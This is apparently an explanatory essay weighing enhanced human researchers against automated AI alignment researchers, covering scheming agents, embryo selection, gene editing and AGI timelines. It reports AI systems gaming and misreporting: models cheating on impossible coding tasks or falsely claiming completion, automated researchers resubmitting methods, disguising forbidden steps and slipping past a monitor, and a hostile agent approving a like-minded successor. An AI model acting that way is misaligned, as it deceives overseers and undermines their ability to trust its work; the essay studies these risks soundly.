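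Another is combining evidence. Suppose ten papers each report a reassuring result that a scheming agent would produce only a quarter of the time. If the papers are independent, a schemer would pass all ten about once in a million. Now suppose that all ten depend on one assumption about how models work, which has a 10% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, the results would look reassuring even if the agent is scheming. A schemer would then pass all ten about 10% of the time. Someone who began with even odds should still think there is a 9% chance that the agent is scheming, although none of the papers contains a mistake.

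People make these errors as well. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that a substance called the luminiferous aether carried light waves, and physicists gave up the idea only after experiments and Einstein's theory undermined it. Science usually recovers because someone tests the idea and it fails. But if a team wrongly concludes that a superintelligence is safe and switches it on, the team may not get the chance to correct the error.

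Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI research to be harder to catch than errors in human research. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model being tested. Agents share weights and training data, produce a huge volume of work, and may eventually rely on arguments that no human can follow. Signs of trouble already appear on tasks that are easy to check. When given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time.

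Most of this counts in favour of enhanced humans. They would make fairly familiar mistakes, write at human speed and disagree with each other more than copies of one model do. They might also write to please reviewers, as scientists already do when their careers depend on it, but years of intensive training wouldn't have optimised them for it. Arguments that ordinary people can't follow would be a problem with either kind of researcher. Soares's post imagines regulators facing this problem as they listen to one company whose AI rarely says bad words, another whose AI can't yet deceive people, and another that plans to have a bureaucracy of AI systems solve alignment. He doubts they could tell which proposal was sound, especially since all of them might be unsound.

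### Does each AI only have to align the next one?

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues, in response to Yudkowsky and Soares, that people would align a system roughly as capable as themselves, which would align a slightly more capable one, and so on. People wouldn't have to align a superintelligence, or even check the work of a mind far beyond their own. The work put into oversight would grow along with the systems being overseen, so no generation would face a much harder task than the last.

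The post's more modest version starts with agents that reliably follow instructions on research tasks that would take a human expert a year. Developers ask these agents to build a system that is reliable on two-year tasks. The weaker agents can oversee the stronger system by splitting up the job of grading it, or by asking it questions whose answers they have and it doesn't. For example, they could collect past events that were hard to forecast and have the new system forecast them. After many rounds, the latest system might be trustworthy enough to pass the god emperor test, although the first one wasn't.

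Yudkowsky and Soares reply in their book that a merely human-level AI couldn't solve alignment either, and would admit this if it were honest. An AI that surpassed humanity's geniuses might solve it, but nobody should build or trust such an AI before alignment is solved. The post's writer thinks no single AI needs to surpass those geniuses, because thousands of agents that can each be trusted with a year of research could together do more than any genius.

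The simplest of the commenters' further objections is that alignment might be lost as each generation of AI builds the next. If alignment has a 98% chance of surviving each step, it has about an 82% chance of surviving ten steps and a 36% chance of surviving fifty. This assumes that no generation repairs the faults of the one before. If a faulty system had an 18% chance of producing a sound successor, the probability that the current system was sound would settle at about 90%. A faulty system could make such a repair if it were merely careless or mistaken, but one that knew it was misaligned and wanted to stay that way would have no reason to.

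The chain also has to start with an aligned system. One commenter warned against mistaking systems that aren't yet dangerous for aligned ones. Another thought that doing a year of original research would require an agent to reason about almost anything, including why it follows orders and what it could do instead. The writer replied that the agent's new tasks would still closely resemble its training tasks, so there was no particular reason to expect it to stop following instructions.

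Different levels of ability may also bring different kinds of problems. Fixing hallucination, in which a model invents facts, does little to fix sycophancy, in which it tells users what they want to hear. The same commenter compared the plan with computer security, where fixing old holes doesn't steadily bring the number down to zero, because each new feature adds more. If alignment is like that, experience with one generation will help with the next only up to a point. Someone also asked what would stop companies from using their automated researchers to make AI more capable instead of safer.

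An enhanced team could try the same step-by-step approach when it builds its own AI. It would have to answer the same objections, except the one about the first link, because the people at the start of its chain would have human intentions. That is a considerable advantage, but the team would lose it if the AI it built didn't share those intentions.

### An experiment with automated alignment researchers

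There is now some direct evidence of how well AI systems can do this research. In an April 2026 post, introduced by *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic asked whether language models could help to align their successors. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, its AI agents outperformed human researchers on the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

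In a larger study that August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to fix in small open-weight models. The faults included sycophancy, deception, power seeking and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, four agents surveyed existing research, and then five automated researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each researcher proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and submitted its code to a monitor. If the monitor approved, the researcher trained the model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the result, and the researcher shared it with the others.

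The score was based on how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A model that went from 40% to 70% on a safety benchmark closed half the gap to 100%. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the overall score was the geometric mean of their results, so a method that left one benchmark unimproved scored zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made a model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

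The automated researchers reduced all ten faults. In every case, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they nearly always helped in Petri audits, in which an AI auditor tests the model in simulated situations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When the agents had only one benchmark to optimise, the gains didn't generalise, which is a warning about relying on a single proxy.

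For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best automated method did better than their ideas on all seven faults they worked on, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea. Anthropic reports that automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best, but the humans couldn't revise an idea after seeing how it performed. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference to their results.

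In another trial, which bears directly on the successor argument, Claude Sonnet 5 had to align an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with only around 2,400 examples, brought the model's score on a Petri audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. So a weaker model can considerably improve a stronger one's behaviour, at least when the gap in capability is very small. However, Sonnet was optimising for the same kind of audit that measured its success, which may make the result look better than it is.

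The study is strong evidence that AI can already do useful alignment research when a benchmark can measure whether the research worked. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose such problems, and they cite Bowkis and colleagues on the danger of automating research on problems without such a benchmark. They didn't test whether the agents could discover a fault that nobody had described, or whether the improvements would survive heavy reinforcement learning on other tasks. Some faults might appear only after days of independent work, and half an hour of training wouldn't help in studying those. The version on Anthropic's blog has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but "well-characterized" is more accurate.

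The study also can't show whether the repaired models mean well. Even the deception benchmarks measure behaviour, specifically whether a model under pressure states something it has otherwise shown it knows to be false. A model could score well because it had learned to be honest or because it had learned what honesty tests look like. The unseen benchmarks and the audits make the second explanation less likely for small models, which probably aren't capable of much pretence. They would be less reassuring about a model as capable as the researchers.

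### What if the researcher is secretly hostile?

Some of the automated researchers cheated. After the runs, a monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases the agent had resubmitted the same method for another chance at a higher score. In others, the agent imitated the format of a benchmark while trying to get past the monitor, or disguised a forbidden step from the reviewer. None of these methods became the reported solution to any fault. But Opus 4.8 also did the reviewing, so it may have missed cheating that it wouldn't recognise as such. Chen and colleagues also say that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

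A hostile agent would be much worse, because it could approve a successor that shared its aims. Bowkis and colleagues set this danger aside to concentrate on honest errors, and their plan requires that the first agent not be scheming. Every later assessment depends partly on the agents before it, so a mistake about the first one could undermine all the rest. The writer who favours the successor argument points out that a hostile agent would have to disobey its instructions on a task very like those it had trained on. That makes sabotage less likely only if the agent has learned to follow instructions, rather than just to appear to follow them.

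Using many agents doesn't automatically help. In another study on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did.

A hostile person on an enhanced team would be in a weaker position than a hostile AI. Her colleagues wouldn't be copies of her, so she would have to get a flawed design past all of them or find others willing to help. Even if she were selfish, she would want to survive whatever the team built, though she might try to make it obey her. A hostile AI might not care whether any humans survived, although it too would have to worry whether its successor would serve its purposes.

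But if nobody else could understand her design, her colleagues would be no better placed than a human reading the work of a hostile AI. Yudkowsky and Soares want the enhanced team to build a superintelligence whose workings the team understands, instead of growing one through training. Soares has suggested that, with real understanding, several independent teams could write small programs by hand that do things only trained networks could do before, and could predict strange failures in advance. People could demand the same of AI researchers and refuse to use any result that an outside team couldn't reproduce. They would then have to do without any discoveries that the more capable researchers couldn't explain to them.

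## How far could enhancement go, and could it come in time?

Comparing an enhanced research team with an AI one is useful only if someone can produce the enhanced team. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt) sets the most demanding target. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, he argues that people alive today probably can't solve the philosophical problems behind safe AI in the few decades available. He therefore wants to create many people whose abilities are seven standard deviations above the mean. That would be an IQ of 205, which about one person in a trillion would reach by chance, and only around a hundred billion people have ever lived. Yudkowsky and Soares's target of one or two steps beyond Einstein is vaguer and may be lower.

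### Choosing among a few embryos

Parents can already use one of the methods. In IVF (in vitro fertilisation), a clinic fertilises eggs outside the body, often producing several embryos. A laboratory can read the DNA of a few cells from each, and a company can turn the results into polygenic scores, which the parents can use to choose which embryo to implant.

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, calculated what this could achieve at best. They assumed that the genetic part of IQ varies among a couple's embryos with an SD of 7.5 points. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 SDs above the mean, so the best of ten embryos would gain 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points, over one chosen at random. This would require a perfect score. With a real one, the average gain from ten embryos is roughly

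IQ gain = 1.54 × 0.71 × accuracy × 15

Accuracy here means the correlation between the score and IQ. The 0.71 is included because a couple's embryos vary less than unrelated people do. An accuracy of 0.35 gives about 5.7 IQ points.

Karavani and colleagues, in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), put the gain from embryo selection at about 2.5 IQ points with the technology of the time. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* gives 6 points from ten embryos, even with the best polygenic score that genetic association studies could yield. An older analysis, *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, used data from 2016 and 2017 and put the upper limit at 9. Extra embryos don't help much. The best of fifty is only 2.25 SDs above the mean, so going from ten embryos to fifty raises the gain by less than half. *How to Make Superbabies*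 estimates 12 points for the best of 500, far more embryos than a couple could produce by ordinary IVF.

Individual children vary widely around these averages. The 2019 study tested its height predictions on real siblings. DNA predicts height much better than IQ, but the child predicted to be tallest was the tallest in only 7 of 28 families, according to Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*. In five of the families, that child was shorter than the family average.

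A few IQ points might matter to parents, but they won't turn an ordinary child into another von Neumann. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years, although gains could accumulate over several generations.

In 2025, American companies began advertising embryo scores for intelligence as well as disease. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a commentary on these companies, explains that some early genetic studies confused the effects of genes with the advantages of well-off families. A company therefore ought to show that its score still works when used to compare siblings.

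Fertility clinics don't offer polygenic screening as standard care, and professional societies have warned that it isn't ready, according to the review *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*. Another review, *Foretelling the Future*, points out that most of the evidence comes from modelling, not from following the resulting children. Polygenic scores also work best for people who resemble the participants in the original studies, as *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* discusses.

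The benefit can be small even for disease. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing* compared choosing embryos by a breast-cancer score with choosing them by ordinary embryo quality. The chosen embryos typically differed by only 10 to 12 points in score ranking, and nobody knows whether that difference would change a child's health.

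Laws on embryo screening vary by country. When the 2019 study appeared, Progress Educational Trust's *Genetic screening of embryos may not lead to smarter babies* reported that British law allowed screening only to prevent serious inherited diseases, while some other countries had no specific rules. In the United States, no federal law prohibits parents from choosing embryos by a score for intelligence.

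### Is fifty points realistic?

Benson-Tilsen's estimate of a 50-point gain depends on much stronger selection, by ten standard deviations on a score whose accuracy he rounds down to a third. A child of average parents would then have an expected IQ of 150.

That would be remarkable, but it is less than half of his seven-SD target. Reaching the target would require a better score, even stronger selection, or parents whose children would be exceptional anyway.

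Even an accuracy of a third may be an overestimate for this purpose. Researchers usually measure accuracy among unrelated people, so the measure can partly reflect family advantages, whereas a laboratory can change only a child's own genes. Comparing fraternal twins with each other largely removes this problem.

Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025), in *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities*, made this comparison with several thousand people from a long-running British twin study. The score's correlation with general cognitive ability was 0.30 among unrelated adults but only 0.15 between twins. For height, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.53. Much of the gap for cognitive and educational traits disappeared when Lin and colleagues adjusted for the family's income, education and occupations.

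A company's researchers reported a much better result in 2026, using 4,642 pairs of siblings. Their score correlated at 0.41 with a short reasoning test among unrelated people and at 0.36 between siblings. After correcting for the unreliability of the test, which takes only a few minutes, they estimated a correlation of 0.46 with the underlying ability. The correction is reasonable because parents who select an embryo care about ability, not luck on one test. It would also raise Lin and colleagues' figure somewhat. But the company kept the details of its score secret for commercial reasons, so nobody else can fully verify the result, and one of the paper's three reviewers recommended rejecting it for that reason.

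The choice of figure makes an enormous difference to Benson-Tilsen's sum:

| Accuracy | Where it comes from | IQ gain from ten SDs of selection | Selection needed for a gain of seven SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Lin and colleagues, between twins | about 22 points | 47 SDs |
| 0.33 | Benson-Tilsen's rounded figure | 50 points | 21 SDs |
| 0.46 | The company's score, between siblings | about 68 points | 15 SDs |

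The scores will probably improve, since geneticists keep collecting larger samples and better tests. But the table also assumes that the tenth SD of selection raises IQ as much as the first. Lin and colleagues looked for signs that their score worked differently at the extremes and found none for cognitive traits. That is mildly reassuring, but they had cognitive tests from only about 2,200 unrelated people, so their sample would contain hardly anyone more than 3.5 SDs from the mean, let alone ten.

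### Getting to ten standard deviations

Choosing the best of ten embryos raises the score by only about 1.1 SDs, so larger gains would require repeating the selection. *Iterated embryo selection*, a reference article on the idea, credits Carl Shulman with first describing the technology in its current form in 2009. A laboratory would choose the best embryos, turn stem cells from them into eggs and sperm, and combine these into new embryos to choose from. At 1.1 SDs a round, a gain of ten SDs would take nine or ten rounds, and probably more, because the embryos would become more alike and leave less to choose between. The children from the final round would still need to grow up, but the earlier generations would exist only in the laboratory.

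The main obstacle is making the eggs and sperm. Millidge notes that scientists have managed it in mice but not in humans. In September 2025, a team at Oregon Health & Science University reported making human eggs by moving the nucleus of a skin cell into a donor's egg. Most of the resulting embryos soon stopped developing, and the survivors had abnormal chromosomes. The method also uses up a donated egg for each egg it makes, so even a perfected version wouldn't supply as many eggs as iterated selection requires.

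Benson-Tilsen hopes to avoid making embryos at every round. Meiosis is the cell division that shuffles a person's chromosomes and passes half of them to each egg or sperm. Biologists cannot yet trigger meiosis in cells that go on growing in a dish. If they could, he calculates, they could select among the shuffled cells repeatedly and achieve more than ten SDs in a few months for very roughly $100,000.

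Benson-Tilsen thinks a harder problem comes afterwards, in giving the DNA the right chemical marks, and he calls this the main bottleneck. These marks help to determine which genes are active, and they differ between eggs and sperm. A cell from a dish may have an excellent genome but the wrong marks, in which case it won't develop into a healthy baby. Biologists only partly understand which marks are right, and they don't know how to put them all in place. One solution might be to assemble the genome from chromosomes in natural eggs and sperm, which already have the correct marks.

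Gene editing would remove the need to wait for good combinations of genetic variants to occur by chance. *How to Make Superbabies* compares embryo selection to tossing a set of coins many times and keeping the best result, and gene editing to turning individual coins heads up. But editing requires knowing which variants to change, and genetic studies often link a stretch of DNA to higher IQ without identifying which variant in it is responsible. Selection still works in these cases because an embryo inherits the whole stretch, whereas editing the wrong variant achieves nothing. Each edit also risks damaging the DNA, and raising intelligence a lot would take hundreds of edits.

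Editing embryos for pregnancy also faces the strictest laws. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited, and a court later sent him to prison. Most countries with a policy on heritable editing forbid it. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for clinical trials that involve it. Two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced in 2025 that they would study embryo editing to prevent inherited disease, not to raise intelligence. That May, major gene-therapy organisations called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing.

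Public opinion is another obstacle. In *New cause area*, a March 2026 post, Benson-Tilsen guesses that about 45% of people support genetic choices for children to prevent disease, and about 30% support them to raise intelligence. One commenter objected to discussing the subject at all, because of the history of eugenics and because the discussion would drive people away from the Effective Altruism movement. Benson-Tilsen answered that he opposes eugenic policies and wants parents to make their own choices. Another commenter thought his intentions were irrelevant, since he wouldn't control how a society used the technology.

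### Raising the intelligence of adults

Enhancing adults would save the twenty years it takes a child to grow up, and it would let us choose people already known to be decent. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit for adult gene editing is two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. A gain of 45 points would bring someone with an IQ of 160 to 205, which is Benson-Tilsen's target.

He thinks the real gain would be smaller because many genes that shape the brain are no longer active in adulthood, the periods in which a child learns easily have passed, and many brain cells would never receive the edits. Medicine is also a long way from attempting anything similar. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with an editing drug designed for his mutation, but it had to correct only one gene, in the liver, which readily takes up such drugs from the blood. Improving intelligence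 would mean changing many variants in billions of cells behind the barrier that protects the brain from substances in the blood.

A more basic problem with brain interfaces is that programmers don't know what a computer should compute to make someone a better thinker. Benson-Tilsen sees more promise in using electrodes to connect distant parts of a brain, since neurons can already use signals from one another. A large effect would probably need more than a million connections. Current implants provide fewer than 10,000, and their electrodes kill more neurons than they record from. Linking two people's brains might need only about a hundredth as many connections, so he thinks it will probably be feasible soon. However, he isn't sure the pair would be much better at philosophy than two people who talk to each other.

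Benson-Tilsen expects brain emulation to take longer than genetic enhancement. In 2024, scientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 86 billion, or 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram leaves out most of what an emulation would have to reproduce. Benson-Tilsen also mentions transplanting at least 100 million laboratory-grown neurons into a brain, and finding signalling molecules that would restore a child's ability to learn, but he doesn't claim to know whether either would work.

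Adult methods might therefore be no faster. In a 2026 *FAQ* on whether AGI will come too soon for genetic enhancement to help, Benson-Tilsen argues that geneticists can learn from the billions of people already alive, but someone with a new treatment for adults has no such data. After treating a volunteer and waiting a year, the researcher would have one result. The volunteer might score higher merely from having taken the test before, or might need years to develop the new ways of thinking the treatment made possible. Animal tests can help show whether a treatment is safe, but not whether it makes a person better at mathematics.

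He expects this work to take decades without a very large investment. Genetic enhancement can draw on research into infertility and inherited disease, whereas there is little other demand for the methods adult enhancement needs. Still, he says he would probably drop his own work and join if someone started an adult programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

### Forty to fifty years, and a trillion dollars

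Millidge thinks producing enhanced people on a very large scale would require five technologies: eggs and sperm made from other cells, artificial wombs, cheap and reliable embryo sequencing, much larger and more precise genetic studies, and editing that can change many places in a genome at once. He expects developing and deploying them to take 15 to 30 years. The first children would then need about 20 years to grow up, and more years to solve the problems people wanted them for. He estimates a minimum total of roughly 40 to 50 years from late 2025, when he was writing, which means about 2065 to 2075 at the earliest.

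A smaller project could start sooner, because producing the few hundred or few thousand children who might become alignment researchers wouldn't require artificial wombs, which matter only if someone wants millions. Even if the genetic methods were ready in ten years, which would be very fast for medicine, children conceived in 2036 would be only about twenty in 2057. Specialised AI might speed up the laboratory work, as Yudkowsky and Soares hope, but it wouldn't make the children grow up faster.

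Millidge also estimates the cost. He takes $100,000 as the price of producing one enhanced child, which is roughly what IVF and a surrogate mother cost today. If someone spent $1 trillion a year, about what he thinks companies are spending on data centres, the money would produce 10 million children a year:

$1,000,000,000,000 ÷ $100,000 = 10,000,000

He calls the estimate extremely rough. Sequencing vast numbers of embryos, which today's IVF doesn't involve, would add to the cost, but automation could reduce it. The $100,000 includes a human surrogate, and nobody could find 10 million surrogates every year, so the calculation depends on the price of an artificial womb that doesn't exist. It also leaves out the cost of raising the children, which can easily exceed $100,000 for a middle-class American family.

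For a research team, money is a much smaller problem. A thousand children at the same price would cost $100 million, a tiny amount compared with what AI companies spend. But very few people are working on human enhancement. Benson-Tilsen asks whether readers would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety or the third working to speed up human enhancement. Some funding exists, including a round of grants for "human self-enhancement and empowerment" from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, described in *SFF’s HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I’d like to see*.

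If the aim were only to raise average intelligence, removing lead from children's surroundings would be far cheaper. A commenter on *New cause area* claimed that one charity does this for less than $1 per IQ point. Benson-Tilsen would also welcome lead removal, but he doesn't expect it to make the most intelligent people much more capable.

### When might AI get there?

Current forecasts differ by decades, partly because they concern different events.

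- OpenAI, in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), gave March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher. This is a company's goal and not an independent forecast.
- Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a chance of about 30% by 2027, and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, of an AI successor built with no human involvement. The Decoder reported this in *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (May 2026).
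- On the forecasting site Metaculus, in its list of questions on AGI as of July 2026, about 1,900 forecasters gave October 2032 for the "first general AI system". This means a single system that can pass a long and searching conversation test, do well on exams and programming problems, and assemble a model car.
- The Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, used a demanding definition. The AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100 and, if so, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, gave 2047.

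On any of the first three forecasts, AI would arrive before a child conceived today had finished school. The experts' forecast leaves more time. If there is an 80% chance of AGI this century and half of that chance falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%. Enhanced adults might then arrive before AGI, even on a schedule close to Millidge's. But the institute has warned, in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

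Not all of these events are what Benson-Tilsen is worried about. He uses "AGI" to mean a system that would probably take over the world soon after its creation, and an automated researcher in 2028 might fall well short of that. He concedes in the *FAQ* that genetic enhancement is "almost totally useless" if such a system comes within 15 years, but he doesn't think anyone should be more than about 80% confident that it will.

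He argues mainly that today's models have acquired most of their abilities by imitating what people have written. They are good at things people have demonstrated many times, but they still need far more examples than a person does and are worse at coming up with good new concepts. Rapid progress on those familiar tasks would therefore not show that researchers had found everything they need for AGI. He also doubts that AI will greatly speed up the most important research, because writing code isn't what holds it back.

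This is a reasonable argument for being uncertain, but it would be risky to rely on it for a forecast of several decades. Developers are working hard on both of the weaknesses he describes, and a system might be dangerous without learning as efficiently as a person. One commenter on *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* had spent years researching this kind of enhancement before leaving to work on AI alignment. They thought genetic engineering could do a lot over several generations, but that there wasn't nearly enough time for even one.

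### Why the plan depends on a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares want AI companies to stop first, even if enhancement goes well. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they imagine that medical advances made with help from weaker AI raise some people's intelligence well past Einstein's. They think even these people probably couldn't work out how to build a safe superintelligence in time while companies were competing to build an unsafe one. The purpose of enhancing them is to make a solution possible at all, so other people have to give them the time to find it.

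They also say it is very uncertain whether the enhancement plan would work, although biotechnology researchers have told them of promising approaches. They want people to explore other options as well, and they add that someone who rejects human enhancement altogether can still agree with them about shutting down frontier AI development.

Benson-Tilsen also makes a pause in AI development the top priority, but he thinks work on enhancement is worthwhile even if nobody can be sure of getting one. He illustrates this by supposing that AGI has a constant chance of arriving each year, given that it hasn't arrived already. With a 5% chance each year, the probability of getting through n years without AGI is 0.95 to the power of n:

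- After 40 years it is about 12.9%.
- After 50 years it is about 7.7%.

If enhanced people would make the world safe as soon as they were ready, having them ready in 40 years instead of 50 would reduce the risk of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points. If the chance of catastrophe were 10% each year, the reduction would be about 1 point. He considers even that very valuable, because the catastrophe is human extinction.

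The calculation rests on two strong assumptions, that AGI is always catastrophic and that enhanced people always succeed. Under these assumptions, the odds are poor without a halt. In the first case, AGI would arrive before the enhanced people about 87% of the time, even if the work took ten years less. In the second, it would arrive first more than 98% of the time. If governments stopped AI development for 20 of those 40 years, with a 5% annual chance of AGI in the remaining years, the probability that enhanced people arrive first would rise from 12.9% to about 36%.

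Benson-Tilsen points out that a year's progress on enhancement does as much good as an extra year of pause in AI research. He also argues that a pause is wasted if nobody uses it to prepare for its end, because governments can't expect to suppress every line of AI research indefinitely. In his view, people who decline to start work on enhancement in 2026 because AGI seems close may regret it in 2036 if AGI still hasn't come.

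One commenter on *New cause area* suggested reversing the order by building a safe AI first and then asking it to develop human enhancement quickly and safely. That would make sense if today's researchers can align AI without help from more intelligent people. Anyone who thinks they can't would object that the proposal assumes the problem enhancement is meant to solve has already been solved.

On Millidge's timetable, a halt would have to last most of the rest of the century to protect the whole plan. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975, so a ban can last that long on paper, but the Soviet Union belonged to it and secretly ran a huge weapons programme for years. A ban on AI would have to work better than that, and it would also have to cover some of neuroscience. Millidge points out that if scientists understood the brain well enough, they could write its algorithms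 into a computer or upload a person directly, and would have AGI before the enhanced children grew up.

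## Would more intelligent humans lower or raise the danger from AI?

If enhancement works and large numbers of enhanced people grow up before anyone builds AGI, some might solve the alignment problem, but others would probably take jobs at AI companies and bring the danger closer. In November 2025, Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt) explained why he expects enhancement to lower the risk of human extinction from AI. In January 2026, he listed the reasons he could think of why enhancement might raise that risk.

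### Why more intelligence might help

He starts with an argument that he admits isn't really a proof. Making humanity less intelligent wouldn't lower the risk. It would be a strange coincidence if today's level of intelligence happened to be the safest one. So making people more intelligent would probably lower the risk.

This applies the reversal test, which Bostrom and Ord devised in *The Reversal Test* (2006) to detect status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. They cite a survey in which Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of those with very reliable service wanted to keep it, and only 6% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Among those other customers, 58% wanted to keep their service and only 6% preferred the more reliable service.

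To apply the test, you ask someone who opposes raising some quantity whether lowering it would be good. If they think that would be bad too, they're claiming the present value is a local optimum, meaning a small change in either direction would make things worse. Few possible values of a quantity are local optima, so they need to explain why this one is.

Bostrom and Ord accept that people are sometimes right to keep things as they are. Americans, for example, may be right to keep miles and pounds, because switching to metric units could cost more than it is worth. But Bostrom and Ord don't think this reasoning applies to intelligence, and they support their view with a thought experiment. A poison in the water supply slightly damages everyone's brain, and people take a gene therapy that exactly offsets the damage. Years later the poison begins to disappear, so everyone will become more intelligent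 than before unless someone adds more poison. Hardly anyone would want to do that, and they conclude that the therapy would have been a good idea even without the poison. However, readers who share this reaction probably haven't considered how more intelligent people would affect the risk from AI.

Benson-Tilsen also argues that good outcomes take more ideas than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but healing the patient takes a surgeon's knowledge. The builders of AGI may not get a second try, so they would have to work out a safe design in advance. Benson-Tilsen expects extra intelligence to help them more than it helps people who would settle for any large effect.

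However, enhancing researchers won't necessarily let them finish a task that needs more ideas before one that needs fewer. Suppose dangerous AGI is 10 years of work away and alignment is 30. Enhanced researchers who doubled the speed of both would reduce this to 5 and 15 years, so alignment would still come second despite saving more time. If governments also stopped dangerous research for 12 years while alignment research continued, alignment would take 15 years and AGI 17. With the same halt but no enhanced researchers, alignment would take 30 years and AGI 22.

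Enhancement might also weaken the motive for building AGI. AGI developers promise cures for diseases, longer lives and cheap energy, and if millions of geniuses were already working on these, people would have less reason to risk building AGI. This probably wouldn't persuade an AI company, since a machine might be cheaper than a genius, arrive sooner and work without rest. But it might persuade a government that is considering a ban and doesn't want to give up a possible cure for cancer.

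Finally, Benson-Tilsen thinks more intelligent AI researchers would find the danger harder to ignore. People are good at deceiving themselves about distant, abstract risks, but understanding a risk can make it feel close. People who know how HIV spreads, for example, recoil from a used needle even though they can't see the virus. Researchers who now dismiss their critics as ignorant about AI would also find it harder to dismiss many people who plainly knew more than they did.

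### How it could make things worse

Benson-Tilsen wrote *HIA and X-risk part 2* as an exercise in doubting his own work. He doesn't believe every argument he lists, but says some give him pause. He assumes that enhancement would be open to anyone who wanted it, because restricting it to good people would be ethically fraught and probably impossible. This assumption rules out Yudkowsky and Soares's plan to enhance only visibly altruistic people, which makes it harder to show that enhancement would lower the danger.

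His main worry is that more capable people would work on AI. He divides the research that brings AGI closer into "Red" and "Blue". Red research scales up methods that already work in large data centres. Blue research looks for new ideas and needs little more than an ordinary computer. Enhanced people would directly speed up Blue research most, because it is short of difficult ideas. Governments would also struggle to regulate it, since they can detect a data centre but not someone thinking. The money and prestige of Red research would attract enhanced people too. Many young people already join AI companies despite loud warnings, and enhanced ones might do the same. The companies might even hurry to build AGI before the enhanced generation could replace or stop them.

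Alignment research might gain less from more intelligent humans than capabilities research would. People trying to make AI more capable can test their ideas and combine them with other people's, so thousands of fairly clever people can work in parallel. Alignment researchers can't yet experiment on the systems that worry them most. They have to understand the known obstacles before they can make progress on the rest, and they also need patience, humility and the ability to notice their own mistakes, which IQ tests hardly measure. On this view, alignment would benefit from a few extraordinarily intelligent people but not much from a large number of fairly clever ones. That can't be true of all alignment research, since Anthropic's automated researchers made quick progress by trying many methods in parallel. But they worked on known faults with good benchmarks, and Benson-Tilsen is thinking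 of problems that nobody knows how to state properly.

Regulation might benefit least from enhancement. Negotiating a treaty takes legwork, and voters and ministers, most of them unenhanced adults, would need time to change their minds. If research sped up and regulation didn't, researchers could escape regulators' control altogether, as tax evaders and film pirates sometimes do. Disputes about enhancement could make this worse by taking up attention that governments would otherwise give to AI.

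The first people to use a controversial technology might be unusually willing to break rules. Parents who ignored warnings about enhancing their children might raise those children to ignore warnings about AI.

What very intelligent people do today offers some evidence, and it is discouraging. In the comments, one person assumed their own IQ was 145 and estimated that about 11 million people were more intelligent, almost none of whom were trying to reduce the risk from AI. Another commenter pointed out that this figure was too high because average scores are lower in much of the world, and revised estimates ranged from about 1 million to 7.5 million. The exact number hardly affects the conclusion that intelligence may do surprisingly little for strategic competence, the ability to see which problems matter and act on them. Someone replied to the first commenter that enhancement would probably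 still be very valuable, but that good parenting and a healthy intellectual culture would matter a lot too.

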